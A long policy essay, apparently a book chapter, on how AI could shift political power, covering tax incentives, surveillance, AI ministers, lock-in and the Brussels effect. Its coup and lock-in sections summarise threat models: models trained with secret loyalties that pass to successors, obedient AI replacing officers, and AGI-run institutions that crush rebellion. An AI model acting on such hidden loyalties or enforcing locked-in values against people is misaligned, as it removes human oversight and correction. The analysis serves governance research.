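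AI can change a government's incentives by changing where its tax revenue comes from. Suppose wages make up 60% of a country's income and profits 40%, and the government taxes wages at 30% and profits at 15%. For every 100 units of income, it collects 18 from wages and 6 from profits, so workers supply three-quarters of its revenue. If AI reduces the wage share to 30%, the government collects 9 from wages and 10.5 from profits. It then has more reason to keep data centres from moving abroad than to keep workers healthy.

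*Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) compares this future to rentier states, which get their income from oil rather than from taxes on their people's work. It proposes that governments start taxing AI use before they lose the incentive to do so. It also describes most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as living in abject poverty, which is wrong for Saudi Arabia and Oman. Gulf governments give their citizens jobs and subsidies but little say in politics. Their example is arguably the better warning, since it suggests that people could be comfortable and still have no power.

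Political scientists disagree about how far oil causes dictatorship. Haber and Menaldo (2011) followed countries over long periods, some back to 1800, and found that oil and minerals did not generally make them less democratic. Andersen and Ross (2014) replied that the harm appeared after the 1970s, when many governments took over oil income that had gone to foreign companies. If Andersen and Ross are right, it matters a great deal whether AI income goes straight to the government or reaches it through taxes on many owners.

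### How a small group could take power

In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) worry about a faster way to take power, a coup aided by AI. Anyone who wants to seize a country needs soldiers, officials and engineers to cooperate, and some of them may refuse. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners ordered special forces to storm the Russian parliament building. The troops refused, and the coup collapsed within days.

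Suppose an illegal order works only if ten commanders obey, and each has an 80% chance of obeying. If they decide independently, the chance that all ten obey is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. If AI systems that always obey replace eight of them, the chance that the order works rises to 0.8², or 64%. Real commanders watch one another, so their decisions are not independent, but replacing them with such systems would still make the order more likely to work.

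Davidson and colleagues describe several ways a leader could get such obedience. A president or chief executive could openly insist on AI systems that are loyal to him personally. A developer could train a model with a secret loyalty, which the model might pass on if it helps build its successors. A small group could keep the best models to itself and use them for hacking, weapons design and planning. They recommend that AI systems refuse to help with coups, that outsiders audit models for hidden loyalties, and that no single office control all access.

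Nobody has carried out a coup like this. AI can already break into hardened test networks, but it cannot yet occupy a parliament building, so any plotter would still need many people. AI companies also still need their employees, who can resign or talk to a journalist. In July 2026, 1,324 of them signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to pace AI development, according to the Internet Governance Project (2026), a research group at Georgia Tech. An AI company that has automated its research will need fewer employees and have less reason to listen to them.

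### Whether ownership, elections and competition can protect people

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, his reply to Kulveit and colleagues, Davidson doubts that humans will gradually lose power to AI systems. He points out that if AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the human owners of capital. If they did earn wages, companies could build more of them until those wages fell to the cost of running them, and governments could tax whatever was left. He expects economic power to become concentrated among some humans rather than pass to AI systems.

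This seems right about who would legally own the money, but it is not very comforting. The richest tenth of American households own nearly 90% of the shares that households hold. Someone who lives on investments also depends more on the state than a worker does, because if a government confiscates her shares and nobody wants her labour, she cannot earn the money back.

Elections are a better reason for hope. Pensioners do little paid work, yet politicians in most democracies are afraid to cut their pensions because pensioners vote. Legal rights also protect many people whom no employer needs. But pensioners live among people who work, expect to grow old themselves, and staff the police and the courts. No country has tested whether elections still protect people when almost nobody's work is necessary.

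Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues describe only feedback that makes things worse. In their scenario, society slides towards disaster without serious opposition. That would be unusual in history, since most kings who lost power resisted losing it. People may organise against AI, and governments may respond, long before anything becomes irreversible. American states have already passed laws on chatbots in response to parents' anger. But some forms of protest work only while people are needed. A strike puts little pressure on an employer who can quickly replace the workers, so opposition is likely to work better early than late.

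Competition among developers could also disperse power. CERRE argues that private power in AI is more contested than participants in policy debates assume, because the industry beyond the leading models is fragmented and AI may become a cheap commodity. Amazon and Microsoft were among the supporters of that research, but recent events provide some evidence for its argument. In the summer of 2026, Chinese companies released several strong open-weight models, which anyone with enough computing power can download and run.

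Competition helps prevent a coup, because if ten groups have similar AI systems, none of them can easily overpower the others. But it does little about the danger Kulveit and colleagues describe, in which competition itself forces companies and governments to replace people with AI. Open-weight models also have a drawback, because no company or government can cut off a user who has downloaded one, even if that user is planning an attack.

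### Who holds the controls

| | EU | United States | China | Japan, South Korea, Singapore, UK, India |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who can inspect a leading model | The AI Office | Auditors the developer hires; federal agencies if the developer agrees | The CAC and local cyberspace offices | Public laboratories, if the developer agrees |
| Who can stop it | The AI Office, within the EU | The developer and, in practice, the Commerce Department | The CAC | Regulators at home; the developer or its government everywhere |
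| Who gets most of the profit | Owners of foreign companies | Owners of American companies | Private and state owners of Chinese companies | Owners of foreign companies |
| What citizens can do against the controller | Vote, sue, complain to a regulator | Vote, sue, complain to a state attorney general | Complain; contest a particular penalty in court | Vote and sue at home, with little hold on foreign developers |

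Review of AI models under the American executive order of 2 June is voluntary, but the government has other powers to restrict them. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals, including those in the United States, from using Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The ban ended on 30 June. The Internet Governance Project reports critics' complaints that the order's review had no written standards and no appeal, and that the government could punish companies that did not take part.

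This is the clearest example so far of what foreign dependence means for a hospital in Leeds or a bank in Osaka. A department in Washington, which neither British nor Japanese voters can remove, made a decision that stopped a tool from working for eighteen days. A second supplier helps only if it is subject to a different government or if the customer can run the model itself. Chinese open-weight models meet both conditions, which partly explains their appeal, but they may also bring Beijing's restrictions on political answers.

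EU officials can refuse what companies offer, but they cannot make a developer in California build what Europeans would prefer. The EU model is therefore better at preventing abuse by companies than at giving Europeans a share of the power or the profit. CERRE recommends combining the AI Act with stronger competition enforcement, in partnership with countries in a similar position.

The Chinese state can also redirect companies. When the entrepreneur Jack Ma criticised financial regulators in 2020, they halted the share sale of his company Ant Group days later. A Chinese company is therefore unlikely to take power from the Party, but citizens have few formal ways to resist the two together. Citizens have some informal power because the Party wants growth, employment and public order. In November 2022 people in several cities protested against Covid lockdowns, and the government dropped most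 restrictions within weeks, though the cost of the lockdowns and the spread of the virus also contributed. According to both arguments, AI will weaken this kind of influence.

CERRE sees US federal policy moving closer to China's in one respect, as Washington tries to influence the whole AI industry to win a race. The two countries still differ greatly, because American companies can sue their government and voters can replace it. But the concentration of the industry makes this balance less stable. CERRE notes that officials can watch a few big companies more easily, but such companies are also better placed to get officials to serve their interests.

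### National security and surveillance

Much of the state's most intrusive use of AI falls outside the rules compared here. The EU AI Act exempts military, defence and national security uses, even when a private contractor runs the system, and the EU treaties leave national security to the member states. South Korea's AI Basic Act has a similar exemption. India's government can exempt its agencies from the country's data protection law, and Singapore's main data protection law does not apply to public agencies. In China, a 2017 law requires organisations and citizens to support intelligence work.

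There are good reasons for some of this secrecy. A spy agency cannot publish the training data of a system that looks for foreign agents, and listing the system in a regulator's public register would help the people it looks for. But secret systems can still be subject to control. Britain requires judges to approve many surveillance warrants and has a special tribunal for complaints. The EU's Court of Justice has ruled that governments cannot escape EU law merely by citing national security when they make phone companies keep everyone's data.

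The number of people a government could employ to watch its citizens used to limit surveillance, and AI removes that limit. Suppose a government wanted to spend ten minutes a day reading the messages of each of its 16 million citizens, about the population of East Germany. It would need about 333,000 officers working eight-hour days. The Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had about 91,000 full-time staff. A language model could do the reading instead, without the guilt an officer might feel about spying on neighbours.

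The best evidence of the effect comes from China. Beraja, Kao, Yang and Yuchtman found in *AI-tocracy* (2023) that local governments bought more facial recognition technology after unrest. Weather that usually brings people onto the streets led to fewer protests in places that had bought more of the technology. The companies that won the contracts also became more innovative, so repression and industrial success supported each other.

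Democracies use the same tools with more restraints, but the restraints depend on who is in office. In March 2025 Hungary, an EU member, banned Pride events and let police use facial recognition to identify people who attended. An estimated 100,000 or more people still marched in Budapest that June. In the United States, a report declassified in 2023 confirmed that intelligence agencies buy commercially available data about Americans, which can let them avoid getting a warrant. In early 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The refusal protected citizens, but no one elected Anthropic to decide how the Pentagon may use AI, and another supplier could agree to the uses it refused.

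### What Albania's AI minister decides

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented a chatbot named Diella as a member of his cabinet. According to The Journal's *Albania appoints 'corruption-free' AI-generated 'minister' to oversee public tenders*, Diella was going to make all decisions on public tenders. This transfer of authority has not happened so far.

Shehu (2026), in *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania*, found that Diella was still a chatbot and that there was no public evidence that it made its own decisions. By August 2026 Rama was saying that it would eventually help monitor purchases and evaluate tenders, but the government had not fully explained how, according to IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026). In November it was helping people find services and fill in forms on the government's website,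 where 19 services had become easier to use (Gazeta Telegraf's *Diella ju ndihmon hap pas hapi*). The same month it presented a reform of public purchasing in a video, according to 24 Orë's *Më pak burokraci*. Helping people use the website is useful, but neither that nor presenting government policy requires a minister.

People are accountable for Diella. The decree appointing the cabinet made Rama responsible for creating and running it. The state agency AKSHI built Diella with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI (Pérez, 2026, *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción*), and AKSHI reports directly to Rama, according to Anliker in the Neue Zürcher Zeitung. The actor Anila Bisha sued the Council of Ministers, the agency, a private company and Rama, objecting that the government had used her face and voice for the minister without her consent.

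Prosecutors have accused AKSHI's director and her deputy of rigging tenders, though IntelliNews reports that the case had produced no indictments by August and does not involve Diella's own development. The accusation still shows why it is misleading to call a system incorruptible. Even if an AI can't be bribed, a bidder can bribe the official who sets the weights in its scoring formula. Suppose a tender gives 70% of its points for price and 30% for quality. Bid A costs €10 million and scores 60 out of 100 for quality, while bid B costs €11 million and scores 90. If the cheapest bid gets 100 price points and others get proportionally fewer, B wins with 90.6 points to A's 88. If an official changes the weights to 80% and 20%, A wins with 92 points to B's 90.7.

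If Diella ever evaluates tenders, Albania could reduce this risk by publishing the formula before companies bid and letting losing companies appeal to people outside AKSHI and the prime minister's office.

### AI in the UAE's lawmaking

The United Arab Emirates has a more serious plan. In April 2025 its cabinet approved an office to help draft and review laws with AI. The government expected this to speed up lawmaking by as much as 70%. The planned system would connect legislation with court rulings and public services, so that officials could see how a law works and the system could suggest changes. The government also announced that an AI system would become a non-voting adviser to the cabinet in January 2026. In November 2026 the cabinet's secretary-general, Maryam Al Hammadi, said the government was still developing its "legislative intelligence" system, according to the newspaper Al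 Bayan.

A new UAE decree-law regulates how federal bodies use AI, according to Emirates 24|7's *UAE issues federal decree-law regulating use of AI in government entities* (2026). The law does not let AI take over the roles or decision-making powers of government authorities, and it requires people to review the decisions, recommendations and procedures that AI generates, according to The National's *UAE issues new rules for AI use in federal government* (2026).

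Formally, people still make the UAE's laws, but the public cannot remove these lawmakers. The rulers of the seven emirates hold the highest authority. The federal assembly is advisory, and only half its members are elected, by voters whom the rulers select. An official who reviews an AI-drafted law on rents answers to the rulers, not to tenants. The same drafting tool would be less worrying in a parliamentary democracy, provided that legislators had time to read the bills it drafted, which they would not if it let the government present ten times as many.

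### Signs that people are keeping or losing influence

Kulveit and colleagues point to labour's and consumers' shares of the American economy, which governments already measure. Other figures would show whether people's political influence follows their economic importance.

| What to measure | Recent American figure | What would be worrying |
|---|---|---|
| Labour's share of business output | About 54% in 2025, down from about 63% in 2000 | A further fall that other household income does not replace |
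| Household spending as a share of GDP | About 68% | A long fall while the economy grows |
| Share of federal revenue from personal income and payroll taxes | About 84% in fiscal 2024 | Heavy reliance on a few AI companies instead |
| How often policy follows middle-income people when the rich disagree | About 47% of cases, 1981–2002 | A lasting fall |
| How long an agency can work without its main AI supplier | Unknown | Days |

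The first figure is weak evidence alone, since most of the fall came before AI could have caused it. The fourth figure comes from a reanalysis of nearly 1,800 policy questions by Branham, Soroka and Wlezien (2017), which researchers could repeat every few years. If labour's share dropped to 40% while policy still matched middle-income people's preferences about as often as before, Davidson's confidence in ownership and elections would look justified. If both fell together across several countries with different AI rules, Kulveit and colleagues would have a much stronger case than Davidson.

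The warning signs of a coup would be different, because the economy might be healthy until the day it happened. An inspector or parliamentary committee could check how many people must agree before a police or military AI system acts, how many of them could stop it by refusing, and whether one person can change its instructions alone. Governments would have to keep some of the answers secret, but they could show them to opposition legislators. It would be easier to arrange a switch-off exercise, in which an agency runs for a week each year without its main AI supplier and reports which services failed.

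## Whether early choices about governance can be reversed

Warning signs help only if people can still reverse earlier choices when they see them. Over the past two years, governments have undone AI policies almost as fast as they made them, although some writers on AI expect today's choices to last for centuries or much longer.

### Decades and centuries

People use "lock-in" to describe both a clumsy standard that lasts forty years and a set of values that governs the world for a million. Suppose people have a 2% chance each year of overturning some arrangement. The chance that it survives 50 years is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%, but the chance that it survives 500 years is only about one in 24,000. For it to have an even chance of lasting 1,000 years, the annual chance of overturning it would have to be about 0.07%. Making change difficult may be enough to preserve an arrangement for decades,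 but preserving one for a million years requires something that defeats almost every attempt at change for many generations.

American clubs and associations give a rough idea of how long ordinary institutions last. *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics* (Pierson, 2000) cites a study of groups that had at some time enrolled more than 1% of the population, or half that for groups open to one sex. Of the 40 founded before 1900, 19 stayed above the threshold for at least fifty years, and ten were still above it when the study came out. This is evidence of persistence, as Pierson says, although three-quarters of the groups had fallen below the threshold by then.

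### Why a head start can last

Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, imagines an island where cars arrive all at once and drivers may choose either side of the road. One side gets ahead, perhaps because a dog ran into the road on the first morning, and once it is far enough ahead, everyone joins it. Economists call this increasing returns, meaning that an option becomes more valuable as more people choose it.

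Arthur's model applies to AI rules if countries gain from having the same rules as others. Suppose a country prefers system B to system A by 10 units because B suits its courts. It also gains 0.5 units for each other country that adopts the same system, because its companies can use the same paperwork there. It chooses A once A leads by more than 20 adopters, since the gain from matching them then exceeds 10 units. At a lead of 100, A is worth 0.5 × 100 − 10 = 40 units more to it than B, although it would still prefer B if the two systems had equal numbers of adopters.

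In this model, a subsidy of 5 units for B at the beginning moves the tipping point from a lead of 20 to a lead of 30. At a lead of 100, the same subsidy changes nothing, and only a subsidy of more than 40 units would reverse the country's course. Arthur therefore advises a government with a clear favourite to support it early, but acknowledges that governments often cannot tell which option will turn out best.

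Tipping isn't certain even in the model. If each of 195 countries is equally likely to prefer A or B by 10 units, and each chooses once, in random order, one system gets more than 20 countries ahead in only about a quarter of cases.

The best-known example of an early choice that proved hard to reverse is the QWERTY keyboard. David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, traces its success to the late 1880s, when teachers first taught touch typing on QWERTY machines. Offices bought the machines that typists knew, and typists learned the layout that offices had. By the 1890s manufacturers could change their keyboards cheaply, but retraining typists was expensive, so manufacturers adapted the machines to typists' habits. *Why Are Institutions the 'Carriers of History'?* (David, 1994) extends the argument to organisations, which rely on shared expectations and on codes and channels of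 information that can be as durable as machinery. A regulator that has trained 500 inspectors to read one kind of technical file has made a similar investment.

Pierson argues that politics is even harder to reverse than markets. A customer can leave a bad shop, but a law applies even to people who dislike it. Politicians think about the next election, results are hard to measure, and constitutions are designed to make change difficult. People in office can also rewrite the rules to stay there, so a small advantage in power can grow.

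Waiting, the usual response to uncertainty, can make a technology harder to change. Collingridge (1980), in *The social control of technology*, called this the dilemma of control. Early on, people can change a technology but do not know what harm it will do, and by the time they know, it is too embedded to change easily. Collingridge concluded that governments should focus less on predicting effects and more on choosing options they can later correct.

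### Where the comparison with technology fails

In Arthur's model, adopters must choose a technology as soon as their old machine wears out. They cannot wait, bargain or promote a favourite, but governments can do all three. For example, the UK has waited to legislate on frontier models, and Japan can ask other G7 members what they plan before it legislates.

Governments can also change the payoffs. Suppose the countries using A in the example above agree to accept most of B's paperwork, so that an adopter of the other system is worth 0.4 units instead of nothing. Each adopter in A's lead is then worth only 0.1 units, and the tipping point rises from 20 to 100. The country can keep the rules that suit its courts and still sell abroad.

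Legislation can even reverse an entrenched driving convention like the one on Arthur's island. Sweden drove on the left until 3 September 1967, when the whole country changed sides in one night, although about 83% of voters had opposed the change in a 1955 referendum. No driver could have switched alone, and modest payments to individuals would not have worked, but parliament could set a date for everyone. The change took years of preparation and a government able to enforce it, so a similar change would be much harder in a world with no common government.

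### What could hold an AI policy in place

Among governance choices, technical standards are most like the QWERTY keyboard. Once thousands of companies have built their testing around one European standard for hiring tools, a better standard has to be good enough to justify rebuilding those tests. In *Path Dependence*, Puffert gives railway gauges as a warning. Most of the world's railways use the width that George Stephenson knew from a coal tramway near Newcastle, and Spain kept a different one because conversion would have cost an estimated $5 billion. Software standards should be easier to change than railway gauges, since a company can produce a separate version of a report for each standard.

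Infrastructure lasts because its parts have to work together. An AI chip may be obsolete in five years, but a ministry that replaces its chips will probably buy ones that run its existing software, so it can remain tied to the same supplier after all the original chips are gone. In July 2020, Britain ordered phone companies to remove Huawei's equipment from their 5G networks by the end of 2027, which the government estimated would cost up to £2 billion. Removing the equipment is expensive and takes seven years, but it means the dependence on Huawei is not permanent.

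Organised interests form around both technologies and the rules that govern them. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, attributes the difficulty of late control to groups with an interest in keeping a technology in use. For AI, developers are the obvious example, but a hospital that has replaced its clerks with an AI system would also resist losing it. Regulation also creates supporters, including auditors and companies that have already paid to comply, but only once its duties take effect.

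Habits may form faster than any of these. Behavioural Insights Team's *AI & Human Behaviour* (2025) describes how casual use of AI becomes routine, routines shape how an office works, and the office then finds it harder to adopt other ways of working. It predicted in October 2025 that the next 6 to 18 months would be decisive. Fourteen months later, legislatures are still rewriting the rules on what AI companions may do, so that deadline was probably too early for policy, though it may not have been for people's habits.

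Attachment makes a habit harder to break because the user does not want a substitute. In August 2025 OpenAI removed its GPT-4o model from ChatGPT when it launched a successor, and many users protested that they had lost a friend. The company restored the model for paying users within days but retired it from ChatGPT in February 2026. Replika restored erotic role-play for existing users about a month after removing it. These companies could have refused their users but gave them a delay or a concession. A politician who needed those users' votes might have given them more.

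Legal precedent can turn a small event into a lasting rule. In 1886 a court reporter wrote in the summary of an American railway tax case that the judges considered companies to be protected by the Fourteenth Amendment, which guarantees equal protection of the laws. The judges had not ruled on the point in their opinion, but later courts treated it as settled, and companies have relied on that protection ever since. An early ruling on AI agents could become entrenched in the same way. Statutes, such as the state laws that deny AI personhood, are easier to change. Constitutions are harder to change, and the US Constitution has been amended only 16 times since its first six years, when it was amended 11 times.

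### AI systems that preserve chosen values

None of these mechanisms on its own would keep an early governance choice in place for close to a thousand years. The argument that such choices could be locked in for that long depends on AI doing something that earlier technologies could not.

In 2005 the philosopher Nick Bostrom used the word "singleton" for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top, which could be a democracy, a dictatorship or an AI system. *What is lock-in?* reports a definition by the physicist Jess Riedel that builds on this idea. Under this definition, a singleton's values are locked in if it is an artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning an AI system with roughly the full range of human abilities, and those values do not change. William MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future* (2022) compares history to molten glass, which can be shaped only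 while it is hot. MacAskill worries that whoever holds power when AI arrives could lock in their values before anyone knows whether those values are good.

Lukas Finnveden, Riedel and Carl Shulman set out in 2022 how this might work:

1. An institution stores a detailed record of its values in many digital copies, and corrects any copy that changes.
2. It gives the work of applying those values to AI systems, which do not grow old and can be checked against the record or replaced from it.
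3. It gives the systems enough economic and military power to defeat any rebellion or attack.

"AGI and Lock-In" concludes that an institution run by artificial general intelligence could last for millions of years if most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to set it up and gave it the means to defend itself. Past regimes have ended when the ruler died, the guards refused an order, a neighbour invaded or later generations stopped believing in the regime. The proposed institution would be designed to survive all of these threats, so it could reduce a 2% annual chance of reversal to almost nothing, unlike the switching costs that keep a keyboard layout in use.

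The argument seems sound as a claim about what advanced technology would permit, but it is much less informative about how likely anyone is to do it. Most of the world's powers would have to agree, or one would have to defeat the rest. The AI systems would also have to apply the chosen values faithfully in situations nobody foresaw, and developers cannot yet reliably keep their models to an authorised task. Such a failure would not necessarily leave people free to change course, since a powerful system with the wrong goals might preserve those goals instead.

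Holden Karnofsky has argued that AI could make this the most important century in history. In the Cold Takes post *Weak point in “most important century”*, he names lock-in as a weak point of his case. He described his main account of it as "pretty hand-wavy". Finnveden and colleagues wrote a much fuller account a year later, but it is still an argument about machines that do not exist. It is sensible to treat lock-in over centuries as a serious possibility without applying the term to every policy that is hard to repeal.

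### How good the classic examples are

In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, Liebowitz and Margolis criticize economists for using "path dependence" to describe three different situations. In the first, an early choice lasts but does no harm, like parting one's hair on the left. In the second, the choice turns out badly, but nobody could have known it would. In the third, people knew of a better option and could have taken it, but did not. Liebowitz and Margolis think cases of the third kind are rare, because anyone who spots one can make money by fixing it.

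In a variant of Arthur's model of technology adoption, the first adopter gets a payoff of 10 from technology A and 4 from technology B. After 90 adoptions of A, a newcomer gets 19 from it, but would have got 31 from B if the earlier adopters had chosen it. Adopters who consider only their immediate payoff all pick A. But if someone owns B and foresees its higher payoff, the owner can sell it below cost at first and recover the money later.

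The history of video recorders supports the view that an early lead can be overcome. Sony's Betamax went on sale in 1975, and RCA began selling VHS machines in the United States two years later. VHS was outselling Betamax within months, mainly because its larger cassette could hold the longer recordings customers wanted.

The QWERTY keyboard is a weaker example of lock-in than is often assumed. Puffert accepts that the experiments showing huge gains from the rival Dvorak layout were dubious. Estimates of Dvorak's real advantage run from about 2% to 10%, and retraining typists probably costs more than it saves. The Behavioural Insights Team still cites QWERTY as proof that early adoption can entrench an inferior standard.

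British coal wagons are a better case. In the early twentieth century the railways used small, outdated wagons, many of which belonged to the mines. Puffert cites research by Scott that found that replacing the wagons and the equipment built for them would have cut the railways' operating costs by about 56%. The railways did not replace them, partly because regulations made them carry the old wagons at set rates or compensate the owners. After the Second World War the government nationalised the railways and the mines, and the old wagons soon disappeared.

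Like the rule that protected the wagons, the AI Act's exemption for older high-risk systems makes it cheaper to keep something old than to replace it. In both cases the law causes some of the persistence, so a legislature can remove that part.

Market-based criticism of path dependence has limited force in politics. Pierson points out that nobody can patent a good constitution or raise venture capital for one, so there is little profit in replacing a bad one. Margolis and Liebowitz (1998) limit their finding to private markets and say that less is known about other settings. Their three categories are still useful in politics because they separate harmful persistence from the harmless kind, such as a national AI law that lasts fifty years because it works well.

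### What the reversals of 2025 and 2026 show

AI policy has not been rigid so far. The table compares two technologies that people already used with three restraints that governments removed, replaced or postponed.

| What changed | How long it had been in place | What the change took |
|---|---|---|
| President Biden's executive order on AI | Nearly 15 months | One signature |
| EU duties on hiring tools | Not yet in force | An amending law that postponed them |
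| Colorado's 2024 AI law | Not yet in force | A replacement law |
| Huawei equipment in British 5G networks | About a year | A removal programme lasting more than seven years |
| GPT-4o in ChatGPT | About 15 months | One failed attempt, then retirement six months later |

Restraints seem easier to undo than dependence, but the five cases are not a fair sample. Two of the restraints had never applied to anyone, so no company had reorganised its work around them and no applicant had used them to win a case. The companies that would have paid for these restraints knew it, while the cashier in Lyon, who would have benefited, had no reason to follow the debate. This imbalance would probably shrink once a duty had been in force for some years and people relied on it.

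The AI Act offers a small test of whether early choices can be reversed, because some of its rules had already started when lawmakers reopened it. Its original bans and its duty to ensure that staff understand AI had started on the same day. Lawmakers kept those bans and added another, but weakened the duty.

Governments have also added restraints quickly. Japan went from relying on voluntary cooperation to drafting penalties in about eighteen months, and American states passed a dozen chatbot laws in little more than a year. China's ban on virtual partners for minors ended relationships that teenagers already had, so a government can undo some kinds of dependence if it is willing to upset the people concerned.

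These changes are good evidence that national AI policies are not yet locked in, but poor evidence about whether they can still be reversed in 2036, because Collingridge's dilemma predicts that change is easy early on. Few hospitals or ministries would have to close today if they lost their AI systems. It will be harder for a government to withdraw a system from an office that no longer employs anyone who can do the work.

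### Sunset clauses, reviews and ways back

A sunset clause makes a law expire on a fixed date unless the legislature renews it. Sunset clauses have a mixed record. In 2001 the US Congress gave 16 surveillance powers in the Patriot Act an expiry date at the end of 2005. It made 14 of them permanent in 2006 and renewed the other two repeatedly until they lapsed in March 2020. The federal ban on assault weapons expired on schedule in 2004, because its opponents only had to prevent a vote.

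An expiry date on a rule helps those who prefer what happens once the rule lapses. If a protection for job applicants expires automatically, companies that dislike it can get rid of it by doing nothing. It makes more sense to put expiry dates on permissions, exemptions and emergency powers. The EU could start with the exemption for older high-risk systems and require private companies to comply by, say, 2031.

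Review dates are a mild way to reopen early choices about governance, because a review produces only a report and somebody still has to act on it. They can work if the legislature expects a bill to follow. Japan's data protection law has required a review about every three years since a 2015 amendment, and those reviews led to changes in 2020 and 2026. The amendments were therefore five or six years apart, which is slow for AI. A review could instead begin when something measurable happens, such as when half of a country's benefit decisions depend on one supplier.

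Reversible deployment means introducing a system in a way that lets an organisation go back. A benefits office could keep its data in a format other systems can read, negotiate the right to leave its contract at short notice, and introduce the system in one region before the rest. It could also keep a few staff handling real cases without AI.

Keeping those people costs money every year for something that may never happen. Suppose ten of them cost €500,000 a year and would save €10 million in delays and retraining if the office had to abandon the system. Keeping them is worthwhile if the chance of abandoning it is above 0.5 / 10 = 5% a year. An office with three interchangeable suppliers might reasonably decide against it. An office in Leeds or Osaka that depends on one American model has more reason to keep them, since US export controls cut off access to two American models for eighteen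 days in June.

Some choices cannot be reversed at all. A developer cannot recall model weights that people have already downloaded, and no later policy can make a teenager forget three years with an AI companion. For such choices, Collingridge's advice amounts to going slowly and accepting that other countries may get the benefits first. Competition makes this difficult, because a country that expects its rivals to gain a lasting lead will be reluctant to delay, even if it believes that everyone is moving too fast.

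### How to tell lock-in from delay

Failed attempts to change a policy are better evidence of lock-in than the policy's age, since a policy may last twenty years simply because voters are content with it. If change is only delayed, its supporters succeed after a few elections or when the equipment wears out, as with Britain's removal of Huawei equipment from its 5G networks. A policy is locked in when attempts to change it keep failing even though most people want the change and know of a better option they could afford.

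The difficulty of replacing a supplier is also an early sign of whether dependence on it will last. Suppose a health service estimates every two years how long it would need to replace its main AI supplier. If the estimate falls from twelve months to nine to six, because more suppliers appear and data become easier to move, the dependence is temporary. If it rises from twelve months to twenty to thirty-six, the dependence is becoming more lasting, and the service should act while it still can. A single estimate would not show which is happening, and few public bodies have made even one.

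Nobody can wait to observe lock-in that lasts centuries, so assessing it requires different evidence. Inspectors could look for three conditions for it: AI systems that can enforce a government's orders without human cooperation, instructions that no later government can change, and no rival outside the government's reach. No country meets all three today. The second would be the easiest to prevent, because a legislature could refuse to buy any police or military system whose instructions its successors could not change.

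## Whether one model will spread or several will last

An arrangement is easier to reverse when people can see a different one working in another country. If every government adopted the same model of AI governance, its mistakes would affect everyone, and nobody would have an alternative to compare it with. If several models last, countries can learn from one another's failures, but developers may move to wherever the safeguards are weakest.

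Whether one shared model is better than several national ones depends on whether the harm crosses borders. Suppose ten countries each write their own rule on hiring tools, and each has a 30% chance of getting it badly wrong. On average, three will fail, and those three can copy the countries that succeeded. If all ten share one rule, there is a 30% chance that it fails everywhere.

Suppose each country has a 5% chance a year of failing to stop a model that could help start a pandemic. If ten countries use independent safeguards, the chance of at least one failure in a year is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. If they share one safeguard that works either everywhere or nowhere, the chance is 5%. So there is a good case for letting hiring rules vary and for setting a common minimum standard for the most dangerous models.

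### The Brussels effect

Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, named the Brussels effect in 2012. A company that must follow EU rules in Europe may find it cheaper to follow them everywhere. It then has a reason to ask its own government to impose the same rules on its competitors. Bradford's theory sets five conditions for the effect, and AI meets some better than others.

| Condition | How well AI fits |
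|---|---|
| A large market | Well: the EU has about 450 million people |
| The capacity to enforce rules | Partly: the AI Office has strong powers, but national enforcement may vary |
| Strict rules | Partly: the main duties on high-risk systems do not apply until December 2027 |
| Targets that cannot move away | Well: a developer can leave Europe, but its European customers stay |
| Products that are costly to split by market | Well for training a model, badly for many of its features |

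The last condition depends on cost. Suppose a company could apply EU rules to its sales outside Europe for €2 million a year. If a separate European version would cost €3 million, the company will sell one version everywhere. If it would cost €1 million, the company will sell two versions, and only Europeans will get the protection of the EU rules.

A developer usually trains a frontier model once for the whole world, so a rule about training data is likely to affect everyone. But the developer can easily switch a chatbot's notices or romantic features on and off by country. The Brussels effect will therefore probably be strong for some parts of the AI Act and weak for others, as Siegmann and Anderljung predicted in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022).

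Few legislatures have copied the Act so far. *Burying the Brussels Effect*, from the Washington think tank CEPA, found that among the larger economies only Canada and Brazil were drafting similar frameworks. Canada's bill lapsed when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025. Brazil's bill passed the Senate in December 2024, after industry had weakened some of the high-risk provisions, and went to the lower house. Peru has two AI laws that resemble the EU's, but analysts doubt that officials can enforce them. South Korea borrowed the Act's language of risk but not its large fines. Switzerland chose to make small changes to its existing laws, while Norway is adopting the Act, as it does with most EU single-market law.

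Kazakhstan and Vietnam passed AI laws in late 2025 that, like the EU's, sort systems by risk. Both countries have since joined China's new AI organisation, so a government can borrow a legal technique from the EU without aligning itself with the EU.

Yu Nanping and Shu Zhongsheng call the Brussels effect a "Brussels Mirage" in *Global AI Innovative Governance* (2026), a journal from Fudan University in Shanghai. They argue that rules cannot spread without technological strength behind them. American companies released about 73% of the leading models in 2025 and Chinese companies about 15%. EU companies receive only 6% of the world's funding for AI start-ups.

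This objection is weaker than it looks, because Bradford's theory depends on Europe's importance as a market. The EU's data protection law influenced legislation around the world although Europe had no company like Google or Facebook. The Centre for European Reform's *If the "Brussels effect" fades in tech markets* similarly points out that Europe is still the largest importer of digital services and that its markets are relatively open. Yu and Shu are more convincing on enforcement, because companies do not need to redesign their products worldwide to meet duties that the EU keeps postponing.

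Crum (2025) thinks the Act's influence is better described as "experimentalist governance", in which governments share broad aims, try different methods and revise them as they learn. That fits South Korea and Vietnam better than the idea of countries everywhere adopting the EU's rules. It may also be the healthier outcome. Almada and Radu (2024), in *The Brussels Side-Effect*, warn that the Act's influence could work against the EU's wider aims, since countries that copied its product-safety approach could also copy its weaknesses in protecting rights.

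### American packages and Chinese downloads

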